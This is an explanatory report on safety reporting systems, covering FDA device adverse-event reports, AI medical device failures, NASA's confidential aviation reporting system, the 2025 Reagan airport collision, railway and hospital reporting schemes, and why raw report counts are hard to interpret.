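Headlines overstated how many reports the study could show were late. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* put the late share at about a third. Both figures count every report without usable dates as late. Among reports with usable dates, about 600,000, or 16%, were late. Some of the others were probably late too, but nobody can tell how many.

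Still, 600,000 reports were late, and two-thirds of them were more than six months old when they reached the FDA. They included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Many involved infusion pumps and glucose monitors, which patients rely on every day. The delays matter because MAUDE reports are the most common reason the FDA begins issuing a safety warning about a device.

The study probably missed some late reports. It counted any report within 30 days as on time, so it would have missed a five-day report that took three weeks. It also relied on the manufacturers' own dates, so a company that recorded a complaint a month after receiving it would look a month faster than it was. The researchers could not tell whether the delays harmed any patients.

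More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. This should make the problem easier to fix, because the FDA could start with those three companies. The researchers recommended more active enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. An editorial published alongside the study proposed the more ambitious step of searching data from routine medical care for signs of harm, so that the FDA would depend less on companies to report it.

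### Failures of AI-enabled devices

Reports after sale are especially important for medical devices that use AI, because companies have seldom tested how these devices affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or return visits to hospital.

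Even finding the reports about these devices is hard, because none of the public fields that the FDA describes shows whether a device uses AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, therefore relied on searching a downloaded copy of the database for the names of known AI devices and their makers. Problem codes could not replace that search, because the main software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI and would include Corvane's keypad bug.

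An earlier study, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, counted reports about software that is itself the medical device, such as a program that analyses scans. It found 215 among the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. The number may be low because the software was very safe, because few hospitals used it, or because people did not recognise its failures. The database doesn't record how often the software was used, so it can't show which explanation is right.

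People probably miss many AI failures. When a pump stops or a stapler jams, the person using it can usually see that something has gone wrong. But suppose an AI tool misses a small tumour on a chest scan. The radiologist misses it too, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later at a different hospital. Unless someone goes back to the first scan, nobody will connect the late diagnosis with the software, so nobody will report the failure.

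Even if someone makes the connection, it may be unclear whether the tool malfunctioned. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or to work as intended. If the maker says the tool finds 90% of tumours, it can miss one in ten and still meet its specification. The missed tumour could still be reportable as a serious injury, but only if someone thinks the software may have contributed to the injury.

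A fall from 90% to 80% would be a clearer malfunction, and a dangerous one, because the tool would miss twice as many tumours. No single case would reveal the fall, so a hospital would have to compare the tool's readings with the final diagnoses of dozens of cancer patients. A hospital that discovered it would not have to tell anyone unless it also linked the tool to a death or serious injury.

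## How NASA's confidential aviation reporting works

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on voluntary reports, whereas drug and device companies must report harm to the FDA. People who report to NASA get confidentiality and limited immunity in return. The FAA accepted this arrangement after its own reporting scheme failed.

### From TWA 514 to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was on its way from Indianapolis to Washington National when strong crosswinds forced it to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach. The pilots discussed what altitude the clearance allowed, misread their chart, and descended too early. The plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport.

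The United crew that had made the same mistake six weeks earlier did not realise it until after landing. They told United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting. In NASA's timeline, the warning stayed inside the company. But Linda Connell, who directed NASA's reporting system until early 2018, said in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United had also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, the FAA had the warning but no way to pass it on to TWA.

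The FAA started a voluntary reporting scheme in spring 1975. Connell recalls that it received no reports in its first six months. That may slightly overstate the failure, because *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received some.

Pilots had reasons not to report to the FAA. In 1968 the agency began offering immunity in exchange for reports of near collisions. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the project in 1971. Many people who had helped with the project also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. In 1975 the pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports.

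NASA was a good alternative because it had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers at the Ames centre in California were already studying human error in aviation. Aviation groups would not recommend the new system to their members until the FAA changed it to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. In the first three months it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to its quarterly summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

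### One report from start to finish

Suppose Lena Marsh is a first officer at Tarrant, a fictional airline. On 4 May, as she descends towards an airport, a controller tells her to stay at 7,000 feet. She misreads a crowded chart and sets the autopilot for 6,000. The controller notices and tells her to climb. Nothing worse happens, but Marsh has broken a rule, and she thinks other pilots could easily misread the same chart.

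Marsh fills in a form on NASA's website. Her name and contact details go in the identification strip at the top, and below it she describes the event in her own words. NASA's original form, reproduced in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), asked what happened, how the reporter discovered the problem, what contributed to it and how to stop it happening again. A radar record could show that Marsh was 1,000 feet too low, but NASA would need her account to learn that she misread the chart.

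**Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. Most of the staff have worked in aviation. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases, the reporter's name stays on the report. Marsh's report doesn't describe a crime or an accident.

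An analyst may call Marsh to ask, for example, exactly where on the chart the misleading altitude appears. The analyst can do this because the identification strip has Marsh's contact details, which a fully anonymous system would not collect. In 1979, analysts tried to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those they tried.

If the chart looks dangerous, NASA warns its publisher without naming Marsh or Tarrant, but it cannot order anyone to fix the problem. NASA sends urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. It also raises some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA.

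If Marsh's captain also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record. They then delete the names of people and companies and anything else that might identify them. Airports often become "ZZZ", which AOPA describes as an in-joke among pilots. Marsh's record might say that an airline first officer descended below the assigned altitude on the way into ZZZ. Choosing what to delete takes some knowledge of flying, as Hooey (2021) points out in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, because an editor has to know which details would identify someone and which explain the hazard.

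NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and sends it back to Marsh as proof that she filed. It keeps no copy, so from then on it could not tell the FAA who wrote the report. Confidentiality is weakest before the strip goes back, and the FAA has become less specific about how long that period lasts. In 1976 it said NASA would normally remove identifying details within 24 to 48 hours. A later version of the rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, gave 72 hours. The current version requires only that it be done in "a timely manner".

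**Publication.** Analysts label the finished record by type of event and cause, check it and add it to the public database. NASA then destroys the original. Most reports never get this far. Connell said in 2018 that only about 7% of them appeared online. For the rest, NASA keeps basic facts such as the type of event and aircraft. It fully analyses every report in five categories that it and the FAA chose together:

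- near mid-air collisions
- aircraft flying towards terrain under the crew's control
- critical equipment problems
- critical conflicts on the ground
- loss of control

In *ASRS Database Online*, NASA warns users that it does not check whether the reports are true. Marsh's account is evidence of what she thinks happened, and the controller might remember it differently.

Far more people probably see the monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which has printed excerpts from reports since 1979. In 2023 it had over 33,200 e-mail subscribers and about 742,000 views. An excerpt from Marsh's report in *CALLBACK* could warn other pilots about the chart before the publisher corrects it.

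### What the FAA promises

The terms are in a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, and in the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). They protect Marsh in two ways.

The regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports, and NASA does not hand them over.

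The circular covers **the penalty**. Marsh needs this because the FAA could hear about her descent from the controller. It may then investigate and formally find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
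- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

Marsh knew at once, so her deadline is 14 May. She should also keep the strip somewhere safe, since NASA cannot replace it.

| What Marsh did | Does NASA tell the FAA who she is? | Can the FAA penalise her if it learns of the event elsewhere? |
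|---|---|---|
| Made an honest mistake and filed on day 5 | No | No fine or suspension, but it can record a violation |
| Made the same mistake and filed on day 15 | No | Yes |
| Made the same mistake three years after an earlier recorded violation | No | Yes |
| Broke the rule on purpose | No | Yes |
| Had an accident | Yes | Yes |
| Committed a crime | Yes | Yes |

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose can still report it without revealing her identity to the FAA, as long as it was not a crime and caused no accident. But the report won't protect her from a penalty if the FAA finds out some other way.

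The recorded violation harms Marsh even without a penalty, because it removes her protection from penalties for the next five years. She can still file reports during that time, and NASA will keep her name out of them.

The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports. The ban is a regulation, whereas the waiver is a policy in a circular that the FAA says does not have "the force and effect of law".

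### The fight over immunity in 1979

The original waiver was much more generous. If anyone reported an event within five days, the FAA gave up disciplinary action against everyone involved. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and if it missed that deadline, the waiver applied anyway. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had independent evidence.

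Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver in March 1979. He argued that reporters did not need it, since NASA had shown that it could keep their names secret, and that the waiver hindered enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to give up another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the FAA already knew about most of the problems described in the reports.

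Pilots, controllers and their allies in Congress objected. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, pointed out that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time. NASA's staff had looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Eisenbraun recounts that some pilots misunderstood the plan and thought the FAA could build cases from their reports. This misunderstanding was a reason for caution, because pilots who believe that filing a report is risky won't file it, even if they are wrong.

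Both sides' figures could be right. Few reports concerned a case the FAA was pursuing, but the FAA still lost about a quarter of its potential cases against airline pilots because of the waiver. The question was whether the reports were worth losing those cases.

Bond agreed to a compromise in 1979. Since then, the waiver has covered only people who file their own reports and can prove they did, and the FAA can still finish its investigation and record a violation. People with a previous violation became ineligible. In return, pilots got ten days to file instead of five, and the ban on using their reports against them became a regulation.

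After the waiver was narrowed, the number of reports NASA received each year rose from about 5,500 to 106,087 in 2023. This does not show that immunity is unimportant, because there are now more flights, many airlines forward reports from their own programmes, and the new rule gave every crew member a reason to file separately. But pilots do report for other reasons. According to Connell, about 42% of reports do not involve broken rules.

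### Who is protected

The waiver protects Marsh but not Tarrant, and it protects Marsh's captain only if he also files. In 2020, airline flight crews sent 53% of the reports, private and other general-aviation crews 21%, cabin crew 8%, and controllers 4%. Controllers cannot use the waiver, because a separate FAA programme covers them.

The circular limits only what the FAA can do, so Tarrant could still discipline Marsh if it found out about the descent. Tarrant could not find out from NASA, though, because NASA keeps her name from both her employer and the FAA.

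Tarrant is anonymous mostly because Marsh is. If the public record named the airline, the date and the airport, her colleagues could probably work out who had been flying. The groups that insisted on removing airline names in the 1970s represented pilots, controllers, aircraft owners and consumers. Eisenbraun does not list any that represented the airlines.

Tarrant still benefits. Unlike a hospital looking up a faulty pump in the FDA's database, a passenger reading NASA's cannot tell which company is involved or whether one airline's crews keep making the same mistake.

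This would be a serious flaw if NASA's system were the only source of aviation safety data, but people who report to NASA must still file any report the law requires, and accidents still go to the NTSB. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) describes the system as a way to learn about events that precede accidents, not for whistleblowing or holding anyone to account. Ryan notes that the FAA's October 2026 order on information that industry groups volunteer does not replace NASA's system.

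### A hundred thousand reports a year

NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023. Intake fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, but recovered within three years. It was still about 100,000 a year in 2025, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an issue of NASA's *CALLBACK*, celebrates the program's half century of continuous operation.

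The staff is small for this amount of work. In 2018 it had 28 full- and part-time employees, all from a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The system had received 94,302 reports the year before, or roughly 3,400 per employee, which may help explain why so few reports reach the public database. The FAA reimburses NASA for running the system, but NASA pays for the director to protect the system's independence. Connell said that funding had been flat since 1997, although intake had doubled between 2007 and 2016 alone. When NASA asked for public comments on the system in 2025, some people feared cuts, but AOPA had been told the review was routine.

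The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management, and Connell had said the same about reporters' identities three years earlier. Both had an interest in saying so, but their claims are credible because a pilot whom the FAA punished over a leaked report would have had every reason to complain, and nobody had done so in 45 years. NASA also has little to leak, because it returns the identification strips and destroys the original reports.

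### What the reports have changed

Some of the changes are now routine. Connell credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight, such as take-off and landing. She also says they helped show why controllers should give a pilot an altitude to maintain before adding "cleared for the approach". The lack of such an instruction contributed to the TWA crash. The NTSB also investigated that crash, so the new wording can't be credited to the reports alone.

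The local changes are easier to trace. On a dark night in the 1970s, a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot towards high ground at 3,500 feet. The pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report NASA had received, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. At Tucson, a controller assigned another pilot 3,500 feet and then turned him towards a mountain 3,699 feet high. The pilot knew the area and refused. The FAA made changes there too after NASA found that the event was part of a pattern.

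More recent alerts have led to smaller fixes:

- An airport lowered the default brightness of its new runway lights after a report that they were spoiling pilots' night vision.
- Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" marking a closed area that crews found hard to see in bad weather.
- A chart publisher corrected an arrival altitude that it had printed as 2,000 feet instead of 3,000.
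- A solar power plant in the California desert changed the position of its mirrors after pilots reported blinding glare.

The FAA had approved the solar plant, so its review had missed or underestimated the danger. Connell asked how anyone would have learned of the glare without the reporting system. Pilots could have complained to the FAA directly, but NASA could combine their complaints and show that the problem was widespread.

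Such successes are a minority of the alerts. NASA sent 2,100 between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 replies, which Connell sorted by what the recipient said:

| Reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Started to act because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
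| Other | 18% |

About 290 alerts, or 14% of those sent, are known to have prompted action. The true share may be higher, since an airport can repaint a sign without replying to NASA. NASA issued 243 alerts in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

A third of the replies disputed the facts or asked for more information than NASA had provided. Confidentiality is probably the reason for some of these. An airport manager who doubts a pilot's account of a confusing taxiway cannot phone the pilot to check, and neither can NASA once it has returned the identification strip.

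## Where confidential reporting has fallen short

Pilots choose whether to report to NASA, so the number of reports about a hazard can't show how common it is. In the late 1990s NASA began designing a survey to measure this directly, but it later refused to publish the answers.

### NASA's survey of pilots

Interviewers for the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service telephoned a sample of pilots and asked how much they had flown recently and how often they had encountered particular problems, such as an engine failure or a bird strike. NASA could then divide the number of problems by the amount of flying to estimate how often each problem occurred and whether the rate was rising.

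According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008), a contractor interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots before the survey stopped in December 2004. The project cost $11.2 million. NASA had also planned to survey controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, but never did.

The Associated Press asked NASA for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, partly because releasing the data could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. The AP reported the refusal in October 2007, and the House science committee held a hearing nine days later.

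Michael Griffin (2007), the head of NASA, told the committee that he regretted the wording. He said NASA had relied on Exemption 4 because its researchers had described the data in a way that suggested it contained confidential business information. But the data consisted of individual pilots' answers about safety, and it's hard to see what trade secrets they could have revealed. *Aviation Safety* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2007) says committee staff could not find anyone at NASA or the contractor who could name one. NASA also had no record of the aviation industry objecting to a release.

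Privacy was a better reason for caution, although the contractor said it had removed personal details within 24 hours of each interview. The pilots' union wanted the data analysed but opposed releasing it in raw form.

Griffin promised to publish everything except commercial secrets and details that could identify pilots. NASA posted a redacted version on New Year's Eve, just as a telephone briefing for reporters began. It ran to more than 16,000 pages, which SpaceNews described as hard to decipher. In February 2008 the committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to analyse the interviews, according to Claims Journal's *Congress Directs Investigators to Analyze NASA Air Safety Data* (2008).

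Griffin also doubted the survey's methods, and this objection deserves more weight. Early estimates for many events were much higher than other reporting systems suggested, and he thought the engine-failure figures looked questionable. Voluntary systems miss many events, which could explain the higher figures, but a survey can also count the same event more than once. Suppose an engine fails on each of 50 flights with two pilots. A survey of every pilot would collect 100 reports, and an analyst who treated each report as a separate event would count twice the true number.

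GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) identified several problems with NASA's survey of pilots. To protect pilots' privacy, NASA had not linked their answers to particular aircraft, which made duplicates harder to remove. NASA also took about a quarter of the survey to decide how far back to ask pilots to remember. GAO still judged that NASA had followed accepted principles in planning and designing the survey, and thought a new team could fix its faults. However, SpaceNews reported that the National Research Council's reviewers concluded that nobody should use the results to assess the safety of air travel.

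Two of the survey's designers, Robert Dodd and Jon Krosnick, defended the data as good enough to analyse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) supported them and pointed to the high response rate, which a congressman on the committee put at 80% for a half-hour interview. That rate makes it less likely that only pilots with complaints took part, but it doesn't rule out double counting. Double counting matters less for trends, which were NASA's main interest. If every engine failure is counted twice in both 2002 and 2003, the percentage change between the two years is still accurate.

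NASA kept the data from the public for three years, but its failure to analyse the data probably did more damage. NASA set up working groups of aviation experts to check it, but they disbanded without agreeing on how valuable the data was. Secrecy contributed to this, because the groups had never seen the raw answers. By 2009 nobody had fully analysed the interviews, and they were too old to be much use for assessing current risks.

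### The programmes that airlines run

Most large airlines also collect safety data themselves, under agreements with the FAA. Suppose Tarrant, the fictional airline whose first officer Lena Marsh descended to the wrong altitude, has joined all the main programmes.

Marsh can report her mistake to Tarrant through the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reads the report and decides whether to accept it. If it does, nobody can discipline her on the basis of the report. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Reporting to NASA would not protect Marsh from her employer. In 2021 the FAA counted 262 companies with such programmes.

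Under **Flight Operational Quality Assurance**, Tarrant downloads data from its aircraft after ordinary flights and looks for patterns, such as crews who often land too fast at one airport. This doesn't depend on Marsh reporting anything. Forty-six US operators had approved programmes in 2021.

Tarrant can also report its own violations. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, it avoids legal action if it broke a rule inadvertently, tells the FAA before the agency finds out some other way, stops the violation at once and commits to a lasting fix. The FAA doesn't release disclosures that qualify to the public. The program may get problems fixed sooner, but passengers don't learn that Tarrant broke the rule.

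The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) combines data from many companies. The research organisation MITRE removes identifying details, analyses the data, and gives participants summaries that they can compare with their own records. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, recorder data from over 32 million flights, and FAA radar data from over 120 million. Its membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

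The public can't read the airlines' contributions. Part 193 of the FAA's regulations applies the 1996 law that lets the agency withhold volunteered safety information, and it covers the reports that employees file with their airlines. Even the NTSB has limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, it can request information from ASIAS only about specific US airline accidents, so it generally can't make a request until an accident has happened. The program's board must approve each request, and the NTSB can't publish what it receives without the board's permission.

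### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight operated by PSA Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on a published route that crossed the runway approach. They collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

A helicopter on the published route, flying at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet over the river's eastern bank, would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach. The gap would be even smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the water.

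After the crash, ASIAS analysts searched radar data from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

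Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from aeroplanes they could see. The radar data did not show when this was happening. The 85 closest encounters, which occurred more than twice a month, are much harder to dismiss.

Pilots and controllers had also described the danger in their own reports:

| Source | Close calls near the airport | Who had access |
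|---|---|---|
| Airline employees' reports | 85 with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 with helicopters, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic managers, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 with helicopters, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic managers, ASIAS |
| NASA's reporting system | 33 with helicopters, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
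| FAA near-collision database | 30 of all kinds, 1987 to March 2021 | The public |

In April 2024 a pilot told NASA that a helicopter had passed roughly 300 feet below the plane during an approach to Reagan National Airport, with no warning from air traffic control. The pilot suggested better separation from helicopters flying along the Potomac. Anyone could have found this report in NASA's database, but the event would have looked rare because NASA had published fewer than one such report a year. The FAA's public database was no help because the agency had stopped updating it in 2021 during a change of software.

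The radar data would have shown that close encounters were common, but few of the people who needed the data could see it. PSA had no access to it and did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at Reagan. The pilots' union didn't know of the risk either. The Army had not joined ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and had no system for monitoring its helicopters' flights. The Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Jana Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once.

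Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in other aircraft. When investigators told one operator, it changed its procedures. This suggests that telling operators earlier would have been an easy way to reduce some of the risk.

The FAA has less of an excuse, because its air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of this data. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period.

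Cockpit systems that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft do not give these instructions close to the ground, so they missed many of the encounters between helicopters and landing aeroplanes near Reagan. They gave 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally. Someone who relied on this measure alone could reasonably have thought Reagan was safer than average.

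Controllers at Reagan saw the danger without these statistics. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. It took the dangerous part of the route off its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the crash.

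The NTSB found that limited access to the data, and limited use of it, had made the risk harder to identify, and it listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The first probable cause it gave was that the FAA had placed the route near the runway approach and had failed to review the route or act on recommendations. That order seems right because, although secrecy kept PSA and others from seeing how common the encounters were and the Army chose not to take part, the FAA had both the evidence and the power to close the route.

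The FAA never published the radar counts, although doing so would not have broken any promise of confidentiality, because no pilot or airline had volunteered the data. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter, maintain a public database of these encounters, and tell the operators involved while the evidence is still fresh. The FAA could do all this without weakening the protection for pilots' own accounts.

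### Close calls on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) copied the aviation model in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System. A railway worker who passes a stop signal, for example, can report it to NASA, which protects the worker's identity. A team of workers, managers and FRA officials then looks for the cause and recommends changes. The system protects the worker from discipline by the railroad and penalties by the government.

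GAO found that the FRA and NASA analysed the system's reports well but communicated the lessons poorly. Only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads were members in August 2022, and GAO noted that the lessons mostly stayed within that group. It recommended sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry, partly because success stories might persuade other railroads to join.

The largest freight railroads, known as Class I, were not long-term members, although Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific had hosted early trials, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. They came under pressure after a Norfolk Southern train derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Vantuono reported in *AAR* that the transportation secretary wrote to each of them, and that within days their trade association replied that all seven would join.

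Norfolk Southern agreed to a trial after months of talks. The U.S. Department of Transportation called this a "good first step" and told the other railroads to keep their promises. *Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds* describes a later investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, which found that only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started trials, both limited. By then the FRA had shut down the working group considering how to extend the system to the whole industry. The train drivers' union BLET also reported the shutdown.

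The Rail Passengers Association, which had a member in the group and supports the system, recalls that opponents claimed the aviation industry was dissatisfied with confidential reporting and said there was too little evidence to make a decision. Supporters responded by arranging a briefing from the FAA officials who manage aviation's programmes. Half a century of aviation reports is a lot of evidence that people will use such a system, but it doesn't prove that the system would prevent freight train accidents.

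The limit on discipline is probably a larger obstacle. A railroad that joins the rail system must give up disciplining workers for the events it covers, whereas an airline gives up nothing when its pilots report to NASA. BLET accuses the freight railroads of preferring to punish workers who report safety problems. The union has an obvious interest in limiting discipline, but hundreds of aviation companies have accepted a similar restriction in their own reporting programmes, so the restriction isn't unreasonable.

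The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) published an evaluation of one Class I railroad's trial of confidential reporting. The evaluators gathered information from safety managers and review team members on how the railroad had set up the system and what could work better. Their advice may help other railroads start, but they did not set out to measure whether the trial had reduced accidents.

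Voluntary participation is the main weakness here. After a disaster, the railroads that carry most of the country's freight could promise to join and then stay out without breaking any law. Sharing the lessons only among members made this worse, because companies outside the program did not see the best argument for joining.

### Hospitals and the Patient Safety Act

Hospitals, by contrast, fear that a patient's lawyer will use an honest account of a mistake in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tried to remove that fear. Hospitals can send reports and analyses to a **patient safety organisation**, an outside body that studies errors and advises on how to prevent them. With limited exceptions, the law makes this material privileged, so lawyers can't obtain it by subpoena or through the exchange of evidence before a trial.

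Thomas Hale, the fictional patient, received ten times the right dose of morphine from his infusion pump. His hospital might then write an analysis for its patient safety organisation, saying that it had trained nurses badly on the new pumps. Mr Hale could still get his medical record, because the Act does not protect original records, and the hospital would still have to report the injury to the pump's maker. But he probably couldn't get the analysis, even though it might be the best evidence of the hospital's mistake. Congress accepted this drawback in the hope that hospitals would learn more from their errors.

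HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) notes that by 2019 more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. There were 108 such organisations in 2023. Of the 74 that answered a government survey, 44 worked with hospitals. One served 946 hospitals and another served only one.

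The Act was also supposed to create a national picture of medical errors, but this has gone badly. Patient safety organisations can send reports to a national network of databases, where a contractor removes identifying details. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality then publishes totals and trends. But the agency can't require anyone to contribute, and between 2010 and 2022 only three to 13 organisations did so in any year. The published statistics therefore come from a small and possibly unrepresentative group. The public also can't use them to look up a particular hospital.

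Technical problems explain some of the low participation. The databases accept reports only in a standard format, which about half of the organisations working with hospitals used in 2023. Hospitals may also have to describe the same event differently for several bodies. For example, they report patients' falls to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which uses the data to adjust payments. One patient safety organisation said the Medicare data was of little use because it needed to know how to prevent the falls.

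Some hospitals are also unsure that the law will keep their data confidential. The inspector general found that this uncertainty still made them reluctant to share data nationally 20 years after Congress passed the Act. Pilots have a simpler promise of confidentiality and decades of evidence that NASA keeps it.

Hospitals show little sign of having become much safer overall. The inspector general found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in 2008 and 25% in 2018. We can't tell from these figures what would have happened without the Act, and studies have found that individual organisations helped their member hospitals improve. But hospitals can't report harm they don't notice, and their own systems missed about half of the harm that the inspector general found.

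The largest fault is again that participation is voluntary, this time for the organisations that collect the reports. Secrecy also limits what patients can learn, but weakening the legal privilege would probably make hospitals share even less. Requiring these organisations to send de-identified reports to the national databases would address the problem more directly, as long as the privilege covered those reports too.

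By March 2026 the agency had made smaller changes, clarifying the protections for data in the national databases and promoting ways to involve patients, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. It had not yet finished aligning the programme with other federal safety work or adopting technology that could make contributing easier.

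## What outsiders can calculate from published reports

The number of reports about a product depends on three things:

**expected reports = exposure × event rate × probability of reporting**

Exposure is how much people use the product. The event rate is how often that use leads to the event, and the probability of reporting is the chance that someone reports an event that has happened. Suppose a million people take MR-7, the invented back-pain pill, in one year. One in 10,000 has a dangerous liver reaction, and one reaction in ten reaches the FDA, so the agency can expect about 10 reports. The table shows what might happen the next year:

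| What changed | Users | Event rate | Probability of reporting | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |
| Sales doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 |
| Bad batches made the pill more dangerous | 1,000,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 |
| A news story prompted doctors to report | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 |
| The pill became more dangerous, but doctors lost interest in reporting | 1,000,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 5% | 10 |

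Someone who sees only the last column can't tell whether a higher count came from a bad batch or from higher sales. The count can also stay at 10 while the risk doubles, if sales fall by half.

Real counts are just as ambiguous. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020, but there were also far fewer flights, so the drop didn't show that flying had become safer. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious drug reactions to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so greater use explains only part of the rise. Drugs may have become more dangerous, or doctors and companies may have reported more of the harm.

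### The missing denominator

Merrow knows how many packs of MR-7 it has sold, but the published reports don't include that number. Even the FDA has to estimate drug use from commercial data on sales, prescriptions, hospital bills and insurance claims, because the United States has no national record of drug use that covers every care setting.

FDA staff can then divide the reports by the estimated use. In a guide for its safety reviewers, the FDA (2024) calls the result a reporting ratio and warns that it is not the rate at which the event occurs. In the first row of the table, the reporting ratio is one per 100,000 users, while the true rate is ten per 100,000.

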